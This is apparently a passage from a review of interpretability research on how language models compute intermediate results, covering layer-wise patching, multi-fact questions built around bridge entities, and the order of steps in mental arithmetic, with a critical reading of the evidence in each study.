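In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one kind of learned swap on a grammar task. That swap could not use the directions that normally carry the information, so it was more likely to work through an unusual route. The problem may be rare for ordinary patches, but checking each neuron's range can miss unusual combinations of normal values.

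### Patching curves with no peak

A sweep over layers can also give about the same result at every layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models 300 questions, each followed by either a right or a wrong one-token answer. Marín copied the residual stream from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time, and measured how far the right token's logit recovered. The average recovery was close to zero at every layer in LLaMA-2 13B and about 1 at every layer, including the first, in StableLM-2 1.6B.

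The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported both results. The July revision excludes StableLM-2 because Marín concluded that a bug had copied vectors from near the end of the model into every layer. But a correct patch could produce the same flat curve. The two runs differ only in their last token, so replacing the whole vector there gives the remaining layers exactly the same inputs as in the run with the right answer. Recovery should then be 1 at every layer, and the curve would not show when the model does anything.

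The same reasoning casts doubt on the LLaMA-2 result, which Marín retains. A correct patch at the last token should restore the logit completely, and a patch at any earlier token should change nothing. Instead, recovery averaged about zero across questions, with a standard deviation of nearly 1. Until someone explains this spread, the result is poor evidence that the computation is distributed over many layers. Marín is also cautious about that conclusion and recommends patching spans of layers and particular directions.

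Patching several layers together is useful because each may supply part of a result. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied how misleading examples in a prompt make Pythia-1B choose the wrong label. Patching the output of one attention layer recovered at most 47.8% of the effect, while 1.4% of the 560 possible sets of three layers recovered more than 80%. Researchers who search hundreds of sets should confirm the best ones on new prompts, since some will do well by chance.

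When patching a span of consecutive layers has a larger effect than patching a single layer, the layers in the span don't necessarily all do the same work. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches two or four consecutive layers at once in a model that reads bar charts, and treats the larger effect as accumulated recovery.

When patches succeed at every layer, researchers need to find out what information the patches carry. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained Pythia-410M on factual statements about countries, such as their capitals. The model could complete similar statements but failed when the prompt used a list format. Copying the vector at the answer position from a statement prompt into a list prompt restored the right answers almost perfectly at all seven early layers tested.

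A vector from a statement about a different country worked just as well, and so did one from "The weather today is", which mentions no country. A random vector of the same length never worked. The patch must therefore have carried a cue to complete a statement, and the model then retrieved the fact from the list prompt. If the researchers had patched only from statements of the same fact, they could have concluded that the answer was already present at the first layer, which would have placed its retrieval much too early.

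## Do models find the linking fact first when a question needs several facts?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. The sequential hypothesis is that the model finds Lennon in one group of layers and uses that result to look up Ono in a later group. If so, Lennon should become readable at a lower layer than Ono, and replacing the representation of Lennon with that of another musician partway through the model should change the answer to that musician's spouse.

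### Lennon before Ono

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested the hypothesis on six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions of this form from Wikidata, an open database of facts. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from a shortened prompt. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" may just be naming a famous person, and one that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with her name may associate her directly with the song.

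This left between 70,000 and 75,000 questions per model. The filter can't catch every shortcut, such as a model having memorised a sentence about the wife of the performer of "Imagine".

The researchers sampled a few hundred of these questions that each model solved and a few hundred that it failed despite knowing both facts separately. They then used Patchscopes to look for Lennon above "Imagine" and for Ono above "is". Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it. They found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of solved questions, depending on the model, and the answer in 71% to 86%. They also used attention knockout and two reading methods to look for signs of information moving between the two columns. The table gives the average layer at which each event first showed up in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

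| Event | Solved questions | Failed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable above "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves to "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer readable above "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The events come in the predicted order when the model answers correctly. When it fails, information starts to move before the bridge entity is readable, so the last column may receive that information before it includes Lennon. Biran and colleagues suggest that this causes the failures.

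All six models show the same order in solved questions, but not all of them show the delay in failed ones. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failed questions than in solved ones. The researchers also judged the knockout tests differently, looking for the loss of the right answer in solved questions and for any change of output in failed ones. Using Patchscopes, they found the right answer in the hidden states at "is" in 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. Either the models had already computed the answer and didn't use it, or the extra layers that run after a Patchscopes insertion computed it.

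Both lookups can happen in the lower half of a model's layers. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge entity became readable at layer 27.1 on average and the answer at 30.7. So the sequential hypothesis is consistent with the finding that a model's depth score doesn't rise when questions need more facts.

### Running a late result through the lower layers again

If a model identifies Lennon only in a high layer, the remaining layers may be unable to retrieve his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved one token's residual stream after a high layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved vector at the same token in a lower layer. This lets the lower layers process a result that the model normally computes later.

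Back-patching corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of failed questions, depending on the model and the token patched. The highest figure came from patching Pythia 6.9B at the end of the first clause. In the Llama models, patching the last token of the prompt worked better.

But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs with the source above the target, and the researchers can only tell which one worked by checking the outputs against the answer. Someone who had to choose the layers without knowing the answer would repair fewer questions, so the figures are upper bounds on what back-patching could achieve in practice. Biran and colleagues don't present it as a usable method.

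They are also upper bounds on the share of failures caused by the model finding the bridge entity too late, because with so many attempts, some repairs may be luck. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs behave similarly, so the share of lucky repairs is probably much lower. A good control would still count how often the same search produces some other plausible answer, such as the spouse of a different musician.

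The pattern of successful layers also fits the explanation only partly. At the last token, patches worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as expected if the second lookup needs more time. At the end of the first clause, they worked best when the source layer was low. Those patches may have helped the model with the first lookup, finding Lennon.

### Facts that a model can recall but can't use second

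Better evidence that upper layers lack certain facts comes from a model whose training data was fully controlled. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-fact questions. These questions used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the remaining 5%, the reserved facts, only one at a time.

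The model eventually learned to answer new questions in which a reserved fact led to the bridge entity, but never those in which a reserved fact led from the bridge entity to the answer, even though it could recall that fact on its own.

According to the logit lens, the model had found the bridge entity by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector at that layer with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model could still answer correctly with the replacement, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. It had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

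They argue that the failures occur because a single-fact question never requires the upper layers to look anything up. The lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore learn to retrieve a fact only if some training question uses it as the second step. In support of this, a linear map could predict the final vector from layer 5 almost perfectly on single-fact questions, but much less well on two-fact questions.

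The strongest support comes from the repair, in which the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that facts stored in the lower layers were also available to the upper ones. Accuracy on questions with a reserved second fact rose from near chance to 97% when the other fact was an ordinary one, and to 84% when both facts were reserved. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, a model of the same type reached 79% and 66%. This is similar to back-patching, except that the second pass through the same weights is part of the model and nobody has to pick the layers afterwards.

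Ordinary training text presents many facts in several contexts, so the division between lower and upper layers may be less strict in models trained on it. But learning to combine facts without writing out the steps seems to take a lot of training. The scaling instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a series of controlled experiments, tested pretrained models on a simple two-fact task about birth years, and most stayed near random guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

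### Do other two-step tasks run in order?

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for sequential steps in 15 tasks that each combine two operations. In one, the model has to give the antonym of a word and capitalise it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompt contains five solved examples and no instructions, and never shows the intermediate result "slow".

The researchers first tested how many layers need access to the examples by blocking all attention to them from a chosen layer upwards. The model can't identify the task if the block starts at the bottom layer, but it gives the full answer if the block starts high enough. When the block started in between, the four models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, often carried out only one of the operations and answered "slow". As the researchers moved the start of the block upwards, the share of these partial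 answers fell and the share of full answers rose, so the two curves crossed.

This is good evidence that the model identifies the two parts of the task at different depths. But it could identify the antonym operation first and still apply both operations together.

Yang and colleagues therefore also used the logit lens on prompts without any blocking. When the task was to name a country's capital in lower case, the capitalised name peaked in the middle layers and the lower-case version overtook it later. This is closer to evidence about execution, but several of the tasks end with a change of format, and a model might always settle the format of its output late, whether or not formatting was the second step. The researchers acknowledge choosing tasks with clearly different parts, which makes it easier to see one version of the answer overtake the other.

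In a third experiment, called cross-task patching, they averaged the activation at the last token over 100 two-step prompts and inserted it into prompts for one of the operations, without examples. They scored each operation by

```
strength = (best patched accuracy − accuracy without examples)
           / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)
```

A score of 1 means the inserted vector was as useful as the examples. The average over six tasks in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.66, but the two operations in a task often had very different scores. In the task that turns "fast" into "Slow", the vector scored 0.92 on antonyms and 0.24 on capitalisation. So the model's activations contain at least one of the component tasks in a reusable form. The scores can't show which operation the model does first, because each score comes from whichever layer works best for that operation.

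### Answers without a detectable bridge

A model may also go straight from the question to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on questions it answered correctly. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish one. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director at any layer.

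In 82% of individual questions, the signal for the intermediate result was either very weak or strong, which suggests two distinct ways of answering. Both could give correct answers, and signal strength was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22).

Khandelwal and Pavlick could partly predict which tasks a model would answer directly. They fitted a linear map from the embedding of the input, such as the film's title, to the output vector of the answer. The better this map worked for a task, the weaker the signal for the intermediate result (r² = 0.65). This makes sense for films, since a title may indicate the film's period, and so roughly when the director was born.

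The logit lens misses a lot in lower layers, so its failure to show the director is weak evidence by itself that the model skipped that step. But a version of Patchscopes gave similar results, and the researchers' causal interventions also supported the distinction. Models probably use the bridge entity for some questions and skip it for others.

### Swapping the bridge entity

Replacing the bridge entity gives the best evidence that the answer depends on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this on a larger scale than the spider example, with 50 two-fact prompts. For each prompt, the researchers swapped the bridge entity's Jacobian lens coordinates with those of a random concept from the same category. A swap succeeded if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the new concept. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5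 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These are high rates for a method that replaces one concept with another chosen at random, because the new answer has to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. But they don't rule out that the lens's vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap could change the answer directly.

To test this, the researchers compared two swaps in Sonnet 4.5, each applied over different ranges of layers. One exchanged the intermediate concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", and the other exchanged the answers, such as "8" and "6". The first swap took effect earlier than the second, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which would be about ten layers in a 60-layer model. If the first swap worked only through a hidden answer, both should take effect at the same depth. So in some layers, changing the animal changes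 the answer but changing the number doesn't yet. The simplest explanation is that the model has identified the animal by then but not yet its number of legs.

The lower layers might still hold the answer in a form that the lens's number vectors don't match. The answer swap would then make the answer seem to appear in a later layer than it really does.

The comparison also covers only the trials in which the swap succeeded, so it provides little evidence about the other 30%. In those trials, the model may have answered directly or the lens may have had a poor vector for the concept.

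Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens picks out the part of the activation that matters. For 90 two-fact prompts, they built a separate vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts with different hints at the concept and different questions about it. Varying the questions helps keep any single answer out of the average. They then split each vector into a part that a combination of 25 lens vectors could reproduce, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, and the remainder.

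| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens's own vectors | 60% |
| The part inside the lens space | 61% |
| The part outside the lens space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the inside part held at its original value | 6% |

The small part inside the lens space had most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the outside part works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the lens space. However, holding the inside part fixed also keeps "spider" at its original strength in every layer, so the 6% shows that the inside part usually outweighs the outside part when the two conflict. This is a slightly weaker result than showing that the model never uses the outside part.

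Models that read images provide similar evidence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used 40 questions about the capital of a country identified only by its flag. In one example, which asked for the capital and its administrative division, editing the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Editing the country alone could redirect the answer, but editing the capital as well gave better control.

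### Attention heads that carry the bridge entity

If later layers use the bridge entity, some component has to bring it to the last token. Measuring each layer's importance locates this step only roughly. In GPT-2 Large, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used an attribution method on 100 two-fact questions and found important MLPs in layers 0 to 10 and 17 to 22, and important attention and MLPs in layers 29 to 35. This pattern is consistent with two lookups in sequence, but the attribution scores don't show which fact each group of layers handles.

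*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested individual heads in Gemma 2 27B by copying their outputs from one prompt to another. The target prompt might pair cities with their countries' capitals and end in "Birmingham", so the model should answer "London". The source prompt might pair universities with telephone codes and end in "EPFL", a Swiss university. If a head carries only the country, copying its output from the source run into the target run should make the model answer "Bern", which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

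One pair of heads in layer 24 did this well. When the researchers patched from prompts about universities and telephone codes into prompts about cities and capitals, the capital of the university's country reached the model's top ten predictions in at least 73% of cases and came first in more than 40%. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to whether the prompt asked for a capital or a telephone code. The model therefore seems to represent the country at the last token by layer 24 and then convert it into the requested kind of answer.

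The patch had much less effect when the prompt contained only two examples, and the corresponding heads in Gemma 2 2B were weaker and noisier. The smaller model was also much less accurate, so these heads may be part of why larger models are better at such questions.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for heads of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using the same two-fact questions in five languages. They looked for heads that matter when the model has to find the bridge entity but not when the prompt supplies it:

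```
score = importance for finding the bridge
      + importance for the two-fact question
      − importance when the prompt names the bridge
```

Each term is standardised across all heads. Dropping the heads whose removal didn't hurt performance left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that mattered in every language. Llama's were mostly in layers 14 to 38 of 80, and many of Qwen's were in layers 47 to 57 of 80.

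Removing the shared heads together reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 2 to 8, depending on the model and language. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, this was 39 to 89 times the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. Doubling the shared heads' outputs corrected 12% to 51.7% of failures on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language, compared with averages of 10.2% in Llama and 5.4% in Qwen for random heads.

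This is strong evidence that the heads matter for two-fact questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge entity is weaker. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity only in the layers of a separate set of heads specific to one language, not in those of the shared heads, which had the largest effects. They also read the whole residual stream at a head's layer, so the bridge entity could have come from another component. The two-fact term alone ranked the heads almost the same way as the full score, so some of the heads may help with difficult questions in general.

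### When the answer is readable before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenged the sequential hypothesis in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions that need up to four facts. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using only questions where the model got the full answer and every separate fact right. For four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, which became readable at the last token of the subject at layer 5.6.

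If the model had worked through the facts in order, the answer should have become readable last. Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion. They also checked individual questions in Llama 3 8B where both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable at some layer. The answer became readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of two-fact questions, 46% of three-fact questions and 70% of four-fact questions, so a few extreme cases can't explain the four-fact average.

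Biran and colleagues found a milder version of this. At the last token, the answer became readable slightly earlier on average than the bridge entity in three of their six models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sequential hypothesis, because the model may look up the answer from a bridge entity that Patchscopes can read only at the earlier token position.

### Has the model computed the early answer?

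Llama 3 8B is very unlikely to work through four facts in order by layer 4, because that would require about one lookup per layer, along with the transfers between columns. There are at least three other possible explanations for the early readings.

Some of them are probably noise. The Patchscopes setup inserts the vector from each layer into every layer of the second prompt and generates text three times per insertion. In a 32-layer model, the answer has 96 chances to appear for each layer tested, and one accidental match at a low layer is enough to lower the recorded layer. Liu and colleagues point out that vectors from low layers often produce random descriptions that mention common entities, such as countries and cities, which may happen to match the answer.

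They tried to remove such cases by discarding the 90% of descriptions that were least similar to the question. The inversion on four-fact questions became smaller but did not disappear. When they applied the filter across the whole dataset, the averages were 5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the first bridge entity. When they applied it to each question separately, the averages were 5.1 and 5.9. Similarity to the question is also an indirect way to detect noise. A more informative test would count how often the answer to a different question of the same type appears just as early.

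The early answer could also be a guess from association. Given a question that mentions a footballer, his club and a continent, the model may answer "Europe" without finding the club's country. Biran and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer from a shortened prompt. Liu and colleagues required the model to know each separate fact, but they don't describe excluding such questions. The answer may also come, again, from the layers above the Patchscopes insertion, in which case layer 4 of the original run holds only information that those layers use to work out the answer.

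To test whether the early information matters, the researchers added noise to the subject's embedding, then copied the resulting activations into a normal run, one position and layer at a time. In GPT-J's low layers, the copied activations lowered the probability of the answer more at the last few tokens than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject.

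The argument has a gap because GPT-J, which shows the causal effect, doesn't show the inversion in its averages for four-fact questions. The first bridge entity appears at layer 5.4, before the answer at layer 9.5. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appears first, but the causal effect is weak. The patches also replace everything at the last tokens that depends on the subject, so even GPT-J's result doesn't show that the model was using an early answer.

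Liu and colleagues explain their findings with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract account. It keeps the early recall and later extraction by attention that Geva and colleagues found for single facts, but lets recall happen at later tokens as well as at the subject. The model can reach an answer by several routes, whose contributions add up:

```
P(answer) = P(step-by-step route) × P(answer | step-by-step route)
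          + P(direct recall) × P(answer | direct recall)
          + contributions of other routes
```

The step-by-step route works only if the model recalls every fact. If it recalls each one with probability 0.9, the route succeeds 81% of the time with two facts and only 66% with four. Direct recall should therefore account for a larger share of the correct answers when questions need more facts, which would help explain why inversion becomes more common. It would also fit the direct answers that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in a different model.

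The account is plausible but hard to test, because it is consistent with almost any order of readings. It can also explain back-patching, since inserting a late vector into a low layer could strengthen early recall instead of giving a second lookup more time. Under this account, the step-by-step route is still the most likely one for two-fact questions, so it doesn't conflict with the swaps in Claude.

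A swap could also distinguish the two routes on four-fact questions. Researchers could replace the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B after layer 6, when the answer is usually already readable. If the output changes to match the new entity, the early answer was at most a provisional one that later layers revised. If the output stays the same, and the swap is known to work on shorter questions, the output probably didn't depend on the bridge entity after that layer.

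## In what order are the partial results of mental arithmetic computed?

To complete "42 + 20 + 15 =" with 77, a model could add 42 and 20 in the column above the 20 and pass 62 to later columns, much as Llama models seem to find John Lennon in the column above "Imagine". It could also do all the adding in the last column. Arithmetic is a good test of where and when a model computes intermediate results. There are more than a million ways to pick three numbers from 0 to 100, so the model is unlikely to have memorised all the answers. And if a researcher changes an intermediate value, the new answer is easy to predict.

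In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least computation that Llama 3 8B needs for mental arithmetic. In their prompts, every number is a single token, and the model has to give the answer as the next token. The intact model gets 99.4% of three-number sums right. The researchers restricted the model in three steps and checked after each one how many answers it still got right.

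### How long can the numbers wait?

The first step tests how many layers can run before any column needs information about the other numbers in the prompt. Blocking attention would remove too much, because attention also provides the column above the 20 with the information that its number is the second in a sum, and the model may need this whatever the numbers are.

Context-aware mean ablation removes only the information about the other numbers. For the column above the 20, the researchers run the model on many prompts of the form "A + 20 + C =", average the residual streams at that position after layer l, and put the average in place of the original vector:

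```
new x(i, l) = average of x(i, l) over prompts of the same form
              with the same token at position i
```

The average still reflects the 20, its position and the task, but not the 42, because A varied from prompt to prompt. In the last column, the average reflects the task of adding three numbers, but none of the numbers. The researchers replace the vectors in every column this way after the same layer, then run the remaining layers as usual.

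The altered model's faithfulness is the share of the intact model's right answers that it also gets right. Faithfulness stayed high when the averaging covered the first 15 of the model's 32 layers and collapsed when it covered 16. The model can therefore do without any exchange of information about the numbers in layers 0 to 14 (the paper counts from 0), but needs it in layer 15. So it doesn't need to compute 62 in the first 15 layers.

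The prompts in each average all have the same operators, so the test doesn't show when the model reads those.

### Two layers of transfer

The second step uses attention-based peeking, a form of attention knockout that lists the positions each column may read and blocks the rest. From layer 15 upwards, the researchers let the last column read everything, while every other column could read only itself and the marker at the start of the text. They kept the marker readable because many heads attend to it by default, and blocking it ruins the model's performance. Accuracy did not drop, so the other columns only have to supply their own numbers to the last one.

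In the third step, they reduced the number of layers in which the last column could read the others. Layers 15 and 16 were enough. From layer 17 onward, the rest of the calculation took place in the last column alone. The table shows the faithfulness of this restricted model on several kinds of problem.

| Problem | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
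| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |

The low figure for A − B + C may have little to do with the method, since the intact Llama 3 8B gets only 29.6% of those problems right. Multiplication is a more serious exception. The restricted Llama 3.1 8B lost about half of the right answers, so multiplication seems to depend more on exchanges that the restrictions removed.

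These results show that the short transfer is sufficient, but the intact model might still add 42 and 20 earlier by another route. Mamidanna and colleagues have two pieces of evidence against this. First, in the intact Llama 3 8B, they blocked the last column from reading the other numbers and symbols, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two.

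Second, they removed the 64 attention heads in these two layers one by one, starting with the least useful. With only five heads left, the otherwise intact model still got 98.8% of three-number sums right. Three of the five mostly attend to one number each. The heads for the second and third numbers are in layer 15, and the head for the first is in layer 16. If the model had already added 42 and 20 in the column above the 20, it wouldn't need a separate head to fetch the 42. Because that head is in layer 16, the last column can't easily add 42 to anything before that layer's MLP.

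Other methods give the same boundary. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, swapped the outputs of single attention layers at the last token between pairs of sums that differed in one number. In Llama 3 8B, the second number entered the last column in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer upwards. Accuracy on three-digit addition collapsed if the zeroing began at layer 16 or lower, but barely changed if it began at layer 17 or higher.

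### When do the numbers arrive in other models?

The transfer happens at different depths in different models and is sometimes longer. The table combines results from the swaps in *Modular Arithmetic*, the restricted models in *All for One* and a study of GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers in which the numbers reach the last column |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15–16 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | From 17 |
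| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 28 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 12–19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 9–15 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 9–16 |

The entries for Pythia and GPT-J are the least certain. Both models are poor at arithmetic, so Mamidanna and colleagues tested them only on problems with two numbers, and the restricted versions kept between 44% and 79% of the right answers. No sharp boundary separated the settings that worked from those that didn't, either. Gemma differs because it splits numbers into digits and produces only one digit of the answer per forward pass.

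Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) obtained the GPT-NeoX-20B result in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, using prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". They swapped attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differed in one number or in the operator. Most of the swaps that mattered were in layers 12 to 19. Replacing layer 14's attention output with the one from a subtraction prompt lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

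The same events appear much later in the logit lens. Each of the two numbers became the lens's top token after some attention layer in slightly under half of the prompts, at about layer 21 on average. The plus sign became the top token at layer 37 in 97.6% of prompts with larger numbers, around where the right answer also starts to become readable (layers 35 to 40). The swaps show that the model receives information about the operation more than 20 layers earlier, in a form that the lens doesn't read, so the lens alone would wrongly suggest that this information arrives just as the model finishes the calculation.

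The layer where the answer appeared also depended on the size of the numbers. When the numbers and their sum were below 100, the answer emerged as early as layer 26 and usually ranked first by layers 32 to 34. So even within one model and one operation, the layer where the answer appears varies by about ten.

GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that too few of the numbers reach the last column, because the lens found at most one of them there in 62% of prompts. But the lens also often found only one number in two-number problems, most of which the model solves, so failing to find a number with the lens is weak evidence that the number is absent.

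### What happens in the last column?

In Llama 3 8B, all three numbers are in the last column by layer 16, and the logit lens starts to show the right answer around layer 24. This leaves about nine MLPs for the calculation. The model could use some of them to compute 42 + 20 = 62 and later ones to add 15. It could also add all three numbers at once, since a sum doesn't require an intermediate total. Mamidanna and colleagues looked only for the final answer, so their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

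The model may not handle 62 as a single value. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B that each affect one digit of the answer. In one example, while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units-digit neurons in layers 15 to 24 with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model answered 573. Across 200 pairs of additions in which the second number differed, swapping one group changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

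The researchers conclude that the model computes the digits in parallel and independently. The evidence for independence is fairly good, and the groups of MLP neurons are largely distinct, although together they contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average. The evidence that the model computes the digits at the same time is weaker, because each swap covered about ten layers. The swaps would give the same results even if the units were ready at layer 18 and the hundreds at layer 23.

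They also tested the carry by replacing the units neurons' activations in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries. The model then mostly favoured 572 over 582, so the units digit changed but the tens digit did not go up by one. The carry must therefore depend at least partly on something outside the units group, which may be one reason Dalton's attempts to swap the carry in another model mostly failed.

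### Which operation comes first?

A mixed expression such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" is a better test of sequence than a plain sum, because the model has to multiply before it adds. For *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) wrote 8,547 expressions, with and without brackets, each containing three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators. They analysed the 4,401 that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly.

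The intermediate value, here 9, was the logit lens's top token in at least one layer for 2,799 of these prompts (63.6%). It appeared in layers 16 to 27 of this 28-layer model, most often around layers 18 and 19. In every case, the MLP rather than attention brought it to the top in the layer where it first appeared. This is consistent with attention fetching the numbers and MLPs combining them.

The count probably includes some coincidences. In "6 / 2 + 3 =", the intermediate value is 3, which is also in the prompt, so the lens might show it before the model has divided anything. A useful control would count how often the lens shows the result of doing the operations in the wrong order, such as 2 + 3 = 5 in the first example. In the remaining 36.4% of prompts, the model may have skipped the intermediate value, or the lens may have missed it.

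A linear probe suggested a very different timing, since it could predict the intermediate value well from the activations just after the first layer. But this probe, like the one that adds 4 and 17, can compute much of the answer itself. If two numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of them explains 88% of the variance in their product, so a high score is weak evidence that the model has multiplied them.

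The model may determine the order of operations early. After the first attention layer, a probe on an operator's column could identify with 100% accuracy whether that operator was applied first or second. A classifier could do the same from the operators and brackets in the text, so the probe is weak evidence of a plan. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also swapped selected entries of the vectors for "+" and "*" in a few expressions. In "2 + 3 * 3 =", the swap could make the model prefer 15, the result of adding first, to 11. This result is suggestive, but they selected the entries by how much each one increased the model's preference for the wrong answer.

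### 21, then 42, then 49

The clearest case of sequential arithmetic comes from a much larger model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens on Claude Opus 4.5 as it completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and found the intermediate results, 21 and 42, as well as the answer, 49. All three were absent for roughly the first third of the model and then rose in the rankings together. They separated at around layer 71 on the paper's scale from 0 to 100, where 21 reached first place at the last token position. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

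The gap between 21 and 42 is only approximate because the researchers sampled 25 layers, about four points apart on this scale. A gap of eight points is just two sampled layers.

In an appendix, they test whether the model uses the values at these depths. Suppose they want to replace 21 with 30. They average the residual stream over many prompts in which the sum in the brackets is 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it is 21, and add the difference to the residual stream of the original prompt at one layer:

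```
h' = h + (average of h when A + B = 30) − (average of h when A + B = 21)
```

If the model now uses 30, it should answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The researchers subtract the logit of 49 from the logit of 67, so a positive value means the model gives 67 a higher probability than 49. They repeat this for a range of replacement values and layers, then do the same for the product and the final answer.

| Value replaced | Where the patch changes the model's preference |
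|---|---|
| 21, the sum | Around layer 71 |
| 42, the product | Around layer 79 |
| 49, the answer | Only in the last few layers |

Patching the sum had no effect in layers well below or above 71, which matters more than the order of the three readings. Changing the sum no longer makes a difference by about the depth where the model starts to depend on the product, as one would expect if the model had already used the sum to compute the product. If the model had computed 21 but not used it to compute 49, changing 21 should not have changed the answer at any layer.

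The averages could still encode more than the intended value. Prompts with a sum of 30 contain larger numbers than prompts with a sum of 21, so the patch may also shift the activation's representation of the numbers in the brackets. Gurnee and colleagues swapped lens coordinates in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same expression, and their results make this explanation less likely. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answer depended on which intermediate value 63 replaced, so the later layers must have applied different operations to the two values.

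Sonnet also seems to have merged the "*" and the "2" into a single instruction. The lens showed "doubled" in the last column, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model's steps may therefore not match the written expression symbol by symbol, even when the intermediate results do.

The first addition is much less clear. Swapping the lens coordinates for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does this addition with representations that the lens doesn't capture. But they made the swaps only in the upper half of the model, so Sonnet may instead have finished adding 4 and 17 in the lower half.

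The test covers only one expression, but the lens shows a similar sequence on another task. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens showed "nine" at part of the word "crookedly", then "seven" at the same position in higher layers. This happened even though the model wasn't about to write a number there.

### Calendar and clock problems

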